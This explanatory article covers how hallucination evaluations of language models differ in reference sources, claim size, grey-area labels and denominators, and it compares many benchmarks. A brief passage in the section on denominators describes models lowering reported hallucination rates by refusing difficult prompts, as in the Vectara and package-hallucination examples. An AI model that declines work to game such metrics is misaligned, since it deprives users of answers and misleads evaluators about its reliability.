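# Hallucination evaluation for large language models: how definitions and the size of a "fact" differ across studies

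## How a hallucination evaluation works

In AI research, "hallucination" commonly means fluent text from a language model that is false or unsupported. A hallucination evaluation measures how often a model produces such text, usually as a percentage called the hallucination rate. These rates can differ widely between studies. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of factual questions, the lowest rate in late 2026 is about 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Earlier that year, *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen model configurations without web search, mostly on long answers with citations, and found rates from 53.8% to 85.1%. The models differ, and the newer ones may well make fewer errors, but the two percentages also count different things and divide them by different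 totals.

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to make these predictions on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions. The model doesn't look up facts unless developers also connect it to a search tool. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* states that the model "predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts", and a plausible continuation can be wrong.

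Errors in the training text are one cause of hallucinations, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that a model would produce falsehoods even if it had learned from perfectly accurate text. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur constantly, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one that the training text never gave. A sentence that begins "she was born on" still calls for a date, and 364 of the 365 candidates are wrong. For a simplified setting, they prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often. Later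 training can lower the hallucination rate.

The word "hallucination" came into this field from machine translation. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Lee and colleagues, who altered input sentences in ways that made a translation system produce output unrelated to the source. Researchers on automatic summarization then applied the word to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if that part is true. Both uses continue, but ChatGPT and its successors brought many tasks that have no source document. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) describes how the word now also covers statements that conflict with established knowledge about the world.

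### One answer, step by step

In an invented example, an evaluator tests how well a model answers questions about local history. One question is when the Orrin Street Bridge opened and who designed it. The model replies, "The Orrin Street Bridge opened in 1931. The engineer Ada Finch designed it, and it was the longest bridge in the county until 1960."

The evaluator first collects outputs like this one, and the conditions of collection affect the result. The model may or may not have web search, and the prompt may ask for sources or tell the model it may decline to answer. Fan and colleagues, for example, added an instruction to every question to cite sources within the text, and used another language model to write two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. In their test, the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 60.0% to 30.2% with web search switched on.

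Next the evaluator cuts the answer into units that can each receive a verdict. A person can do this by hand, though in large evaluations a language model usually does it. The bridge answer might yield four claims:

- The Orrin Street Bridge opened in 1931.
- Ada Finch designed the Orrin Street Bridge.
- Ada Finch was an engineer.
- The Orrin Street Bridge was the longest bridge in the county until 1960.

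The claims leave out the word "it" because a checker must be able to understand each one without seeing the rest of the answer. Another evaluator might have split the last claim in two, one for the record and one for the year in which the bridge lost it. Liu and colleagues treat claim extraction as a design decision for whoever builds the evaluation, and any evaluation of free text has to make that decision. Long answers can produce more claims than an evaluator can check. Fan and colleagues drew five claims at random from each response.

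The next step is to find evidence. If the task was to summarize a document, that document is the evidence; otherwise, a person or a program has to search for it. A widely used automatic method is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), in which a language model writes a Google search query for a claim, reads the short snippets returned, and does this five times before deciding whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues object that snippets leave out material deeper in the page, such as a table or footnote, so a true claim can be judged unsupported because the search didn't return the right passage. Their pipeline opens full web pages and PDFs. A language model decides after each round of searching whether the evidence is sufficient, up to a limit of five rounds, and the pipeline then keeps the most relevant blocks of text, about 1,500 words at most.

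Suppose the evaluator finds this entry about the bridge in the town archive: "The bridge opened on 4 May 1932, to a design by the engineer Ada Finch." The entry contradicts the claim about the year and supports both claims about Finch. It contains no information about the county record.

The fourth step is to reach those verdicts. Human readers are the obvious choice for this, but they are slow. Fan and colleagues recruited two postgraduates, who needed around ten hours for ten responses because they had to understand the academic papers behind the claims before judging them.

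An entailment model is a cheaper substitute. It takes a passage and a statement, and classifies whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. With the archive entry as the passage, a good entailment model would return "contradicts" for the year, "implies" for the two claims about Finch, and "neither" for the county record. It checks the statement only against the passage it receives, so the verdict will be of little use if the evidence step retrieved the wrong page.

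Many recent evaluations instead use a general-purpose language model as the judge. The evaluator gives it the claim, the evidence and written instructions, and it returns a verdict, often with reasons. This method is more flexible because the evaluator can specify in the instructions what counts as support and how to treat difficult cases. However, because the judge is also a language model, it can make the same kinds of mistakes it is used to detect.

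The last step combines the verdicts into a score. The reference supports two of the four claims in the bridge answer, so the answer's factual precision (the share of extracted claims that the reference supports) is 50%. For several answers, the score also depends on how they are combined. Suppose the model's only other answer contains sixteen claims, all of them supported. Pooling the claims gives 2 unsupported claims out of 20, a rate of 10%. Averaging the two answers' rates of unsupported claims, 50% and 0%, gives 25%.

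### Evaluating a model and evaluating a detector

A hallucination detector is software that labels text as hallucinated or not. The language-model judge above and the entailment model are both detectors. Qi and colleagues survey 105 evaluation methods, including detectors that use no outside evidence. Some of these check whether a model's output is consistent across attempts, on the idea that invented details tend to change. Others look for signs of uncertainty in the model's internal states.

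Researchers test a detector on texts with labels they trust, normally from people, and measure how often the detector agrees with those labels. The score measures the detector's performance, not how often a language model hallucinates, though tests of either kind are called "hallucination benchmarks". FaithBench, one of the datasets in the survey by Qi and colleagues, consists of difficult summaries that fool the best detectors. The share of bad summaries in such a dataset depends on how the summaries were chosen, so it would be a poor estimate of how often models make mistakes in ordinary use.

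The two kinds of evaluation are connected because a detector's errors affect the model's score. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers contain a hallucination, and a detector flags 12 answers, 8 of them correctly. It has missed two hallucinations and raised four false alarms. The reported rate will be 12% instead of the true 10%, and the gap is that small only because the missed hallucinations partly offset the false alarms.

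For this reason, a careful model evaluation also includes a small evaluation of its detector. Fan and colleagues compared their judge with the consensus of their two human annotators. The judge agreed with the humans on 97.0% of claims when checking whether the cited work exists and matches its citation, and SAFE agreed on 94.0%. Checking whether the work contains what the model attributed to it was harder, and agreement fell to 87.9% for the judge and 81.8% for SAFE. The two humans agreed with each other on 92.5% of claims in this harder check, so even the human labels are a little uncertain. The test was also small, with slightly more than 120 claims from ten responses, all about research papers. The judge's lead over SAFE on the harder check comes to seven or eight claims.

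Labels are generally a weak point in detector benchmarks. If an example is labeled incorrectly, a detector's correct answer counts as an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines the labels in these benchmarks.

### Five choices inside the steps

Anyone running a hallucination evaluation has to decide what to check the output against, which failures count, whether the model's confidence matters, how large a unit of text to judge at a time, and what total to divide the errors by. Research groups make these decisions differently, which can make their results hard to combine. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results into one estimate, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

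Suppose the user in the bridge example had pasted in a newspaper article that dates the opening to 1931 and asked for a summary. The model's claim about the year would then be faithful, meaning that it agrees with the supplied source, but it would still fail on factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world. The evaluator has to decide which of the two to measure before anyone can mark the claim right or wrong.

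Nothing in the archive confirms or contradicts the claim about the county record. Liu and colleagues define an answer as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference, so a claim whose truth is unknown does not qualify. Fan and colleagues are stricter and count a claim as hallucinated if the cited source cannot be found or does not support the content, so the claim about the record could count against the model even if it were true.

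If the model had written that the bridge "probably" opened in 1931, the error would not count as a hallucination under some definitions. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods", but the notes from Kalai's March 2026 lecture at MIT (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026, *Lecture 9*) define a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs, with no condition about confidence.

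The size of the unit matters just as much. The table below shows scores for the same bridge answer at three unit sizes, under a lenient and a strict rule about which failures count.

| Unit that receives a verdict | Only contradicted claims count | Unsupported claims count as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Sentence | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Whole response | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

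Nothing about the model or the evidence changes from one cell to the next, and the rate runs from 25% to 100%.

The hallucination rate also depends on the total by which the errors are divided, especially when a model sometimes declines to answer. If a model answers six of ten questions correctly, answers one wrongly and declines three, its one error is 10% of all the questions, 14% of those it attempted and 25% of those it did not get right. Artificial Analysis uses the last of these totals.

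Vectara, a company that runs a leaderboard for summaries, calculates a model's hallucination rate only over the articles the model summarizes. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate to help readers notice this.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tests how often code-writing models name software packages that do not exist, and reports the results in two ways. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among all the package names it mentioned, at 5.02%, though its difference from the next two of the five models was not statistically significant. It also had the lowest share of responses containing a hallucination, at 2.15%. The main reason for the reversal is that GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51% of the prompts. A refusal mentions no packages, so it does not affect the first rate, but it counts as a response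 and therefore lowers the second.

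## What an output is checked against

In the bridge example, the evaluator checked the model's answer against an entry in the town archive. Checking against a different reference could have led to different verdicts on the same four claims. Published evaluations mostly use one of four references: a document supplied with the task, facts about the world, the text the model learned from, or the state of an environment in which the model acts. Researchers disagree about which of these should define "hallucination".

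### The supplied source and the facts

Summarization is the clearest case of checking an output against a supplied source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) use the field's definition, which counts text the document doesn't support as a hallucination even if it is true. They accept paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. In one of their examples, a system summarizing a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London correctly added that the election was in 2016. The article never gives the year, so "2016" counts as a hallucination.

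Maynez and colleagues tested four systems on 500 BBC articles. Three annotators marked the words that the article did not support, both in the systems' summaries and in the one-sentence summary a journalist had written for each article. Counting only words that all three marked, 73.1% to 79.3% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, depending on the system, as did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had written theirs as introductions and often included true information that the rest of the article did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' summaries were factual and left them out of the next test, in which annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the hallucinated summaries were true.

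The best system produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time, and another 7.8% of its summaries were unfaithful but true. Checking summaries against the facts instead of the article lowers its error rate from 73.1% to 65.3% and widens its lead over the next-best system from 2.2 percentage points to 7.4. The change is fairly modest because most of what the systems added was false, whereas the journalists' error rate depends almost entirely on which reference is used.

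True additions seem to be a smaller part of the problem in later models. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined 100 hallucinated statements from the better models' summaries and found that 83% misrepresented the source and 17% added outside information. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the older systems learned to summarize from the journalists' introductions, which may have taught them to add information.

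*HALoGEN* uses both references in one benchmark. It checks summaries against the source and counts an unsupported statement as an error even if it is true. For tasks without a source document, it checks against facts. For example, it looks up software packages in the official Python index and citations in the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. Ravichander and colleagues name a single source of truth for each task, but acknowledge that sources can conflict and that another evaluator could reasonably choose a different one.

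Automatic judges have trouble distinguishing faithfulness from factuality. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built test cases by adding descriptions to correct summaries. For example, they described Belfast in one version as "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but absent from the source article, and in another placed it in America. The judges had to sort 1,336 summaries into those with no addition, a true addition or a false one. GPT-4o, using the best of their retrieval methods, reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.50, against 0.32 for random guessing. True additions were the main difficulty, because a judge that can confirm a statement from its own knowledge can easily overlook that the article doesn't contain it.

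### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Most later work cites the version in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The survey's example is a summary claiming that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the source mentions trials but not China. Ji and colleagues note that an extrinsic hallucination may be true, and may even be useful background.

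Maynez and colleagues had distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations by where the information came from. One system called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". They classified this as intrinsic because the system built the phrase from material in the article. Under the later survey's test, it would be extrinsic because the article neither confirms nor contradicts it.

### The model's training data

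Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give "extrinsic" a different meaning, although three of them also worked on the 2022 survey. They want to separate hallucination from factuality. They say a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data or with the input, and a false answer that agrees with the training data is not a hallucination. They illustrate this with questions about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training text ends in 2023 may answer "Tokyo", which has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024 but is consistent with its training text.

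Bang and colleagues separate hallucinations from factual errors because an evaluation that mixes them gives developers little help in choosing a remedy. Training a model to decline when it is uncertain can reduce hallucinations, but it gives the model no new knowledge. Connecting the model to a search engine can correct outdated answers. They classify TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, as a test of factuality because a model that repeats a misconception has often learned it from people.

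In *HalluLens*, an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, while an intrinsic one contradicts the input or lacks support in it. The sentence about Chinese vaccine trials is extrinsic in the 2022 survey, but under these definitions it is intrinsic if it appears in a summary. Both usages are current. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older one, while Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality", combining the two references that Bang and colleagues tried to separate in *HalluLens*. Readers need to know which definition a study used to interpret its rate of "extrinsic hallucinations".

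Checking an output against a model's training data is difficult because developers rarely publish that data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have learned from it. One of their tasks consists of 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o gave a wrong or unverifiable answer to 45.15% of the questions it attempted, and they count each of these as a hallucination because the right answer should have been in its training data.

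Another task avoids the problem by using prompts about animals, medicines, businesses and products that do not exist. No training data could support a description of them, so a model that treats them as real has hallucinated. Llama-3.1-405B did so for 6.88% of the invented names and Mistral-7B for 86.36%. The task covers only one kind of failure, but judging the outputs requires much less guessing about what a model was trained on.

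Fan and colleagues agree that hallucination depends on grounding, but object to checking answers against Wikipedia. Even when a question comes from a Wikipedia page, the model may draw its answer from something else in its training data, so an answer that contradicts the page may still agree with the training data. The objection is strongest for long answers, which can go well beyond one page. It is weaker for short questions with settled answers, though even then the model could have learned a wrong answer from another website.

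Their alternative is to rely on the model's citations. If the cited source exists and contains the relevant passage, they take this as evidence that the model is drawing on it. But a real source may never have been in the training data, and a model with web search may have just found it. The method measures agreement with the cited source, which is useful to a reader but doesn't establish agreement with the training data.

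Searching training text brings a further complication, since it can contain names that models seem to have invented. Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections for the names of software packages that models had invented. For OLMo, the only one of the eight models with published training data, they found 28 of 73 names (38%). For Llama-3-70B, they searched C4, a web collection they considered a potential source of its training text, and found 21 of 29 (72%).

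All these packages are errors when the reference is the official Python index. Under the *HalluLens* definition, some might not be hallucinations, since the names appeared in the model's training text. But it isn't clear that this is enough. Some of the names belonged to files within a single project, and others to functions inside a different package, so the text contained no claim that packages with those names could be installed.

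Training data can also contradict itself. Ravichander and colleagues describe a collection that includes both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that falsely say he was born in Kenya. Bang and colleagues do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contains evidence for it. Taken literally, this rule could mean that a model is not hallucinating when it says Obama was born in Kenya.

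### The state of an environment

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as clicking buttons, running commands or sending messages. It can make a mistake without writing a false sentence. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open Mark's chat, but the click failed and Mike's chat stayed on the screen. The agent acted as though the click had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike. To call this a hallucination, an evaluator has to infer which chat the agent treated as open and compare that with the screen.

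Zhang and colleagues define a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or what the agent currently observes. They don't count mistakes of ordinary incompetence, such as picking the wrong menu because the agent doesn't know the software, since the agent hasn't invented anything. To test models under identical conditions, they froze real interactions just before a likely error, asked each model for the next action and had another language model judge it. Among the models with complete results, hallucination rates ranged from 29.0% to 44.2%. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose moments at which agents tend to fail. The judge also agreed with human annotators only about 76% of the time on a sample of 160 cases.

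Liu and colleagues count fewer actions as hallucinations than Zhang and colleagues do. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a submit button that does not exist, which is a hallucination under both definitions. If the agent had instead read the page correctly, ignored the instruction and clicked "Cancel", Zhang and colleagues could count this as a hallucination because it was unfaithful to the instructions. Liu and colleagues would call it a failure to follow instructions, because the agent had no false belief about the page.

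### A definition that leaves the reference open

Liu and colleagues propose a single definition to cover all these cases. It treats hallucination as an inaccurate picture of some world, visible in the model's output, and asks the evaluator to specify that world. The definition has these parts:

- The reference world model, *W*, contains the possible states of the world (*S*), the possible histories (*H*) and the rules for which combinations are allowed (*R*). In chess, these are the positions of the pieces, the moves so far and the rules of the game. *W* can equally be a document, a database or a web page.
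- The view function, *V*, selects the part of *W* that is relevant to an input *x* and available to the model.
- The conflict policy, *P*, determines which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The truth function, *T*, takes the input *x* and a claim *c*, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown" according to *W* and *P*.

A response *y* contains a hallucination if and only if *T(x, c)* = false for at least one claim *c* in *C(y)*, the set of claims in *y*.

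A model can hallucinate about things it had no way to look up. In one example, a model with no documents wrongly answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The view function *V* gives an empty view, but the claim is still false because *W* contains the official record. *V* helps to explain why a model went wrong.

Liu and colleagues begin their paper with an example in which a user gives the model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. If *W* is the passage, the claim that he has no real address is false and the response is a hallucination. If *W* is the real world, both claims are true. An evaluator could also include both the passage and the real world in *W*, and the verdict would depend on which one *P* gives priority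 to.

Liu and colleagues' longer example is a news article about an invented company, TechCorp. The article reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and the chief executive blames supply problems. The model's summary gives the right revenue but says that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. With the article as *W*, they mark the revenue true and the other two claims false. Marking the claim about praise false is debatable, since an executive can explain a shortfall and still praise the company, but the claim about expectations alone makes the summary a hallucination.

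To extend their example, suppose the newspaper misprinted the revenue, and TechCorp's official filing gives $2.4 billion but contains no analyst forecasts. The table shows how the verdicts on the first two claims depend on the reference and the policy.

| Reference and policy | Revenue was $2.1 billion | TechCorp exceeded expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | True | False |
| Filing only | False | Unknown |
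| Both, article prevails | True | False |
| Both, filing prevails | False | True |

The original summary contains a hallucination in every row, but the claim responsible is not always the same. The last two rows differ only in policy. A shorter summary saying only that TechCorp exceeded expectations would contain a hallucination if the article takes precedence, but would be correct if the filing does.

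### Whether the definition settles the dispute

The framework does not specify which reference to use. Bang and colleagues could use the training data as *W*, Maynez and colleagues could use the source document, and they would still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues accept this. They present the definition as a common template and argue that evaluators already make these choices without stating them. They also concede that no complete *W* exists for open-ended questions, so an evaluator has to use something limited and dated, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The result then measures consistency with that snapshot, which may contain errors.

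The template also does not automatically reproduce every earlier definition. Maynez and colleagues count the year "2016" in the Goldsmith summary as a hallucination, but the truth function should return "unknown" if the article does not give the year. In the TechCorp example, Liu and colleagues add a rule that the article is a complete description of the events. With a similar rule, an evaluator could treat anything missing from the article as false, which would make "2016" a hallucination again. Evaluators therefore also need to state whether they count missing information as false. Liu and colleagues do take a side on ignored instructions, which they exclude.

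Some researchers consider hallucination mainly a problem of models answering when they should admit uncertainty. Liu and colleagues agree that admitting uncertainty can prevent false statements, but argue that an agent that misses a button on the page will still fail at its task, even if it admits that it is unsure. Others expect retrieval to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues reply that retrieval improves the model's view of *W*, but that the model can still misread what it retrieves, and some questions require inference that no document contains.

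The last objection is that summarization, question answering and agents need different engineering, so a shared definition is of little use. Liu and colleagues respond that the framework explains why a remedy works in one setting but not another. Retrieval helps when *W* consists of documents, but does much less when *W* is the state of a running program. This is a reasonable case for using the framework to describe evaluations, but it would be stronger with evidence that the framework predicts which remedies will work.

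### Tests in fully specified worlds

When evaluators build the world themselves, they don't have to search for evidence. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to three such settings: simple games on a grid (839 questions), chess positions (350 questions) and records of work on a Linux computer (529 questions). For the grid games and chess, a program calculates the correct answers from the state of the game.

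This setup lets the researchers change the model's input while keeping the world the same. When they presented the grid games as text-character drawings instead of lists of objects, GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate rose from 18.8% to 39.5%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.1% to 3.1%.

The researchers could also create conflicts between sources. In some games a sign contradicts what the agent can observe, and the policy is to trust the observation. Even strong models relied partly on the sign. In chess, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% when the researchers added a line of notation that swapped the positions of two pieces on the board. Conflict may not fully explain such errors, because in one grid game Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated more often with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than with none (28.4%).

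Error rates depended even more on the type of question. In the grid games, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about things directly in view and 25.3% of questions about causes and future events, such as which squares a flood would reach. When the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient, it was wrong 0.1% of the time in the grid games and 23.1% of the time with the computer records.

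Other researchers would not count some of these errors as hallucinations. Fan and colleagues exclude faulty reasoning, so their definition could rule out many of the wrong predictions about floods. The questions with insufficient evidence also do not quite fit the benchmark's own definition. If a model correctly guesses that there is a key in a room it hasn't seen, the claim is true in *W*, but the scoring still treats the answer as a hallucination because the model should have declined to answer.

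The computer records are also less fully specified than the games. GPT-5.4 generated the questions about them from records of changes to the files, and the same process produced the answers. Liu and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5.4 rated as having a clear answer, so its mistakes could end up in the reference.

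## Contradicted, unsupported and harmless statements

Two studies can check the same answer against the same reference and still report different hallucination rates, because they count different mismatches. A model's answer about the Orrin Street Bridge could depart from the archive entry in four ways:

- The answer dates the opening to 1931, but the entry gives 1932.
- The answer calls the bridge the longest in the county until 1960, which the entry doesn't mention.
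- The answer cites the entry for the claim that the bridge carries a tram line. The bridge does carry one, but the entry contains nothing about trams.
- The answer adds that the bridge opened during the Great Depression. The entry doesn't mention the Depression, but the addition is true and few readers would object to it.

Nearly every study would count the wrong year as a hallucination. Researchers disagree about the county record, the tram line and the Depression.

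### How three datasets label them

*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) counts both contradicted and unverifiable statements as hallucinations. Its dataset, FavaBench, has about 1,000 responses from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, in which annotators marked each error and its type. Statements are checked against relevant web pages found by search. Giving Lionel Messi's birthday as 12 June contradicts those pages, which give 24 June. "When free, Messi enjoys singing songs for his family" is unverifiable because no retrieved page settles it. The paper groups two other types with the unverifiable statements: invented things, such as Messi's "famous airplane kick", and opinions, such as calling Messi the best player in the world.

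These three types make up 34% of the errors in ChatGPT's responses and 22% of those from the larger Llama model, so a study that counted only contradictions would leave them out. Evaluators could also classify some of these statements differently. An evaluator who established that there is no airplane kick could reasonably call the claim about it false, and many evaluators would not check an opinion.

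In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents and gives them to the model along with the task. They collected 17,790 responses from six models, which answered questions, summarized news and described restaurants and bars using database records and reviews. Annotators marked each hallucinated span as either a conflict or baseless information. For example, if a passage says that the best 3D ultrasound pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy and the model says 20 to 32 weeks, that is a conflict. If a review praises a restaurant's happy hour and the model adds that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm, the added hours are baseless information. Baseless information was much more common than conflicts.

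If a model states something that isn't in the documents, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards, Niu and colleagues count it as a hallucination even if it may be true. However, they tag the spans that may be true so that other researchers can choose not to count them. The tag covers 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinated spans, or 13.5%. Another tag marks cases in which the model treated a blank database field as "no", for example by writing that a restaurant has no outdoor seating.

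Leaving out the spans that came from blank fields greatly widens the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the restaurant and bar descriptions, GPT-4 produced 354 hallucinated spans and GPT-3.5 produced 384. Blank fields accounted for 209 of GPT-4's spans and 69 of GPT-3.5's, so excluding those leaves 145 for GPT-4 and 315 for GPT-3.5.

Even under a strict rule, annotators can miss statements that it covers. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original *RAGTruth* labels with a refined set and finds that they differ in 1,546 cases. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked no hallucination. The refined set adds 3,540 spans, including 621 inferences stated as fact and 286 in which the model drew on prior knowledge. Some of the added spans are plain errors by the model that the original annotators missed. For example,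 one source reports an illness among 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew".

The kinds of mismatch a study counts also affect how well a detector scores. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) tests a detector on *RAGTruth* and measures recall, the share of hallucinated text that the detector finds. Recall was 76% for evident baseless information and 83% for subtle baseless information, but only 16% for evident conflicts and 18% for subtle ones. Baseless text is probably easier to detect because it contains information absent from the input. This detector would score well in a study of unsupported additions and very poorly in a study that counted only contradictions.

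Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, give the disputed cases labels of their own. Ten models each summarized the same 75 passages, for a total of 750 summaries, and annotators marked spans that the passage didn't support. There are four possible labels for a summary:

- Consistent: the annotators found no hallucination.
- Benign: the summary adds something that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports, and that a reader would accept. One example is a summary that gives President Biden's first name when the passage doesn't.
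- Questionable: people could disagree about whether there is a hallucination, as when a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours".
- Unwanted: the summary contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither inferable from it nor factual.

A summary with several marked spans gets the worst of their labels. The unwanted label covers roughly what the 2022 survey calls intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, except for true additions, which get a different label.

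The categories can overlap. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage claiming that water has a smell and a statement that water is odorless. The statement could be labeled "unwanted" because it contradicts the passage, or "benign" because world knowledge supports it.

Their annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, found the "benign" and "questionable" labels hard to apply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.749 for consistent and unwanted summaries. Agreement fell to 0.679 when the benign label was included, and to 0.582 when "questionable" became a separate category. These figures were measured after a round of discussion, before which agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

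Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and accepted the rest. The best automatic detector reached only 62.3% balanced accuracy, a measure that weights the two groups equally and gives 50% for guessing. Scores were low partly because the study selected passages whose summaries earlier detectors had disagreed about. For nine of the thirteen detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations accepted as consistent, so the grey-area labels were not the main difficulty.

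### One set of labels, three rates

An evaluator using these labels can count the grey summaries as acceptable, drop them from the total, or count them as hallucinations. Bao and colleagues publish enough data to calculate the hallucination rate all three ways. The table shows the number of summaries with each label for four of the models, followed by the three rates.

| Model | Consistent | Benign | Questionable | Unwanted | Grey excused | Grey dropped | Grey counted |
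|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40.0% | 54.5% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 | 5 | 36 | 48.0% | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 16 | 10 | 36 | 48.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 15 | 4 | 7 | 49 | 65.3% | 76.6% | 80.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate is 36 out of 75 if its 26 grey summaries are excused, 36 out of 49 if they are dropped, and 62 out of 75 if they count as hallucinations. It ties with Llama-3.1-70B when grey summaries are excused, but its rate is almost 15 percentage points higher when they count. Phi-3-mini has 13 more unwanted summaries than Claude, but its rate is slightly lower when grey summaries count. These results, from deliberately difficult passages, show that a ranking can depend on how grey summaries are treated.

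Dropping disputed cases shrinks the total, so it gives a higher rate than the lenient method, which keeps them in the total but doesn't count them as hallucinations. The size of the difference depends on how many cases are disputed. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a study of interacting models, sorts 85,022 claims into 77,293 supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. The lenient method gives a rate of 6.5% and dropping the unverifiable claims gives 6.7%, a small difference. Counting them as hallucinations gives 9.1%.

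Published instructions to annotators and judges differ just as much. Under the instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, neither correct details absent from the reference answer nor wrong but vague answers count as hallucinations. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which covers descriptions of images, generally treats a fact as a hallucination if the image can't confirm it. "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. *HalluScore* (2026) labels an answer "no hallucination" if it is right on the main point but partly inaccurate, so some false statements don't affect the label. Annotators record the faulty text separately.

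### Two studies of legal research

An answer to a legal question can be right and still cite a case that doesn't support it. Two studies by overlapping teams, mostly at Stanford University, treated such answers differently.

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, define a hallucination as an answer that conflicts with the facts of the world, which for their questions are the law and the court record. They do not count a refusal to answer as a hallucination. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries to four models without access to a legal database. The fourteen tasks ranged from naming the court that decided a case to stating its central holding.

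On the nine tasks with known answers, the hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The other five tasks had no answer key, so Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice and counted a hallucination if the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses cases where a model gives the same wrong answer twice, so the rates for these five tasks are lower bounds.

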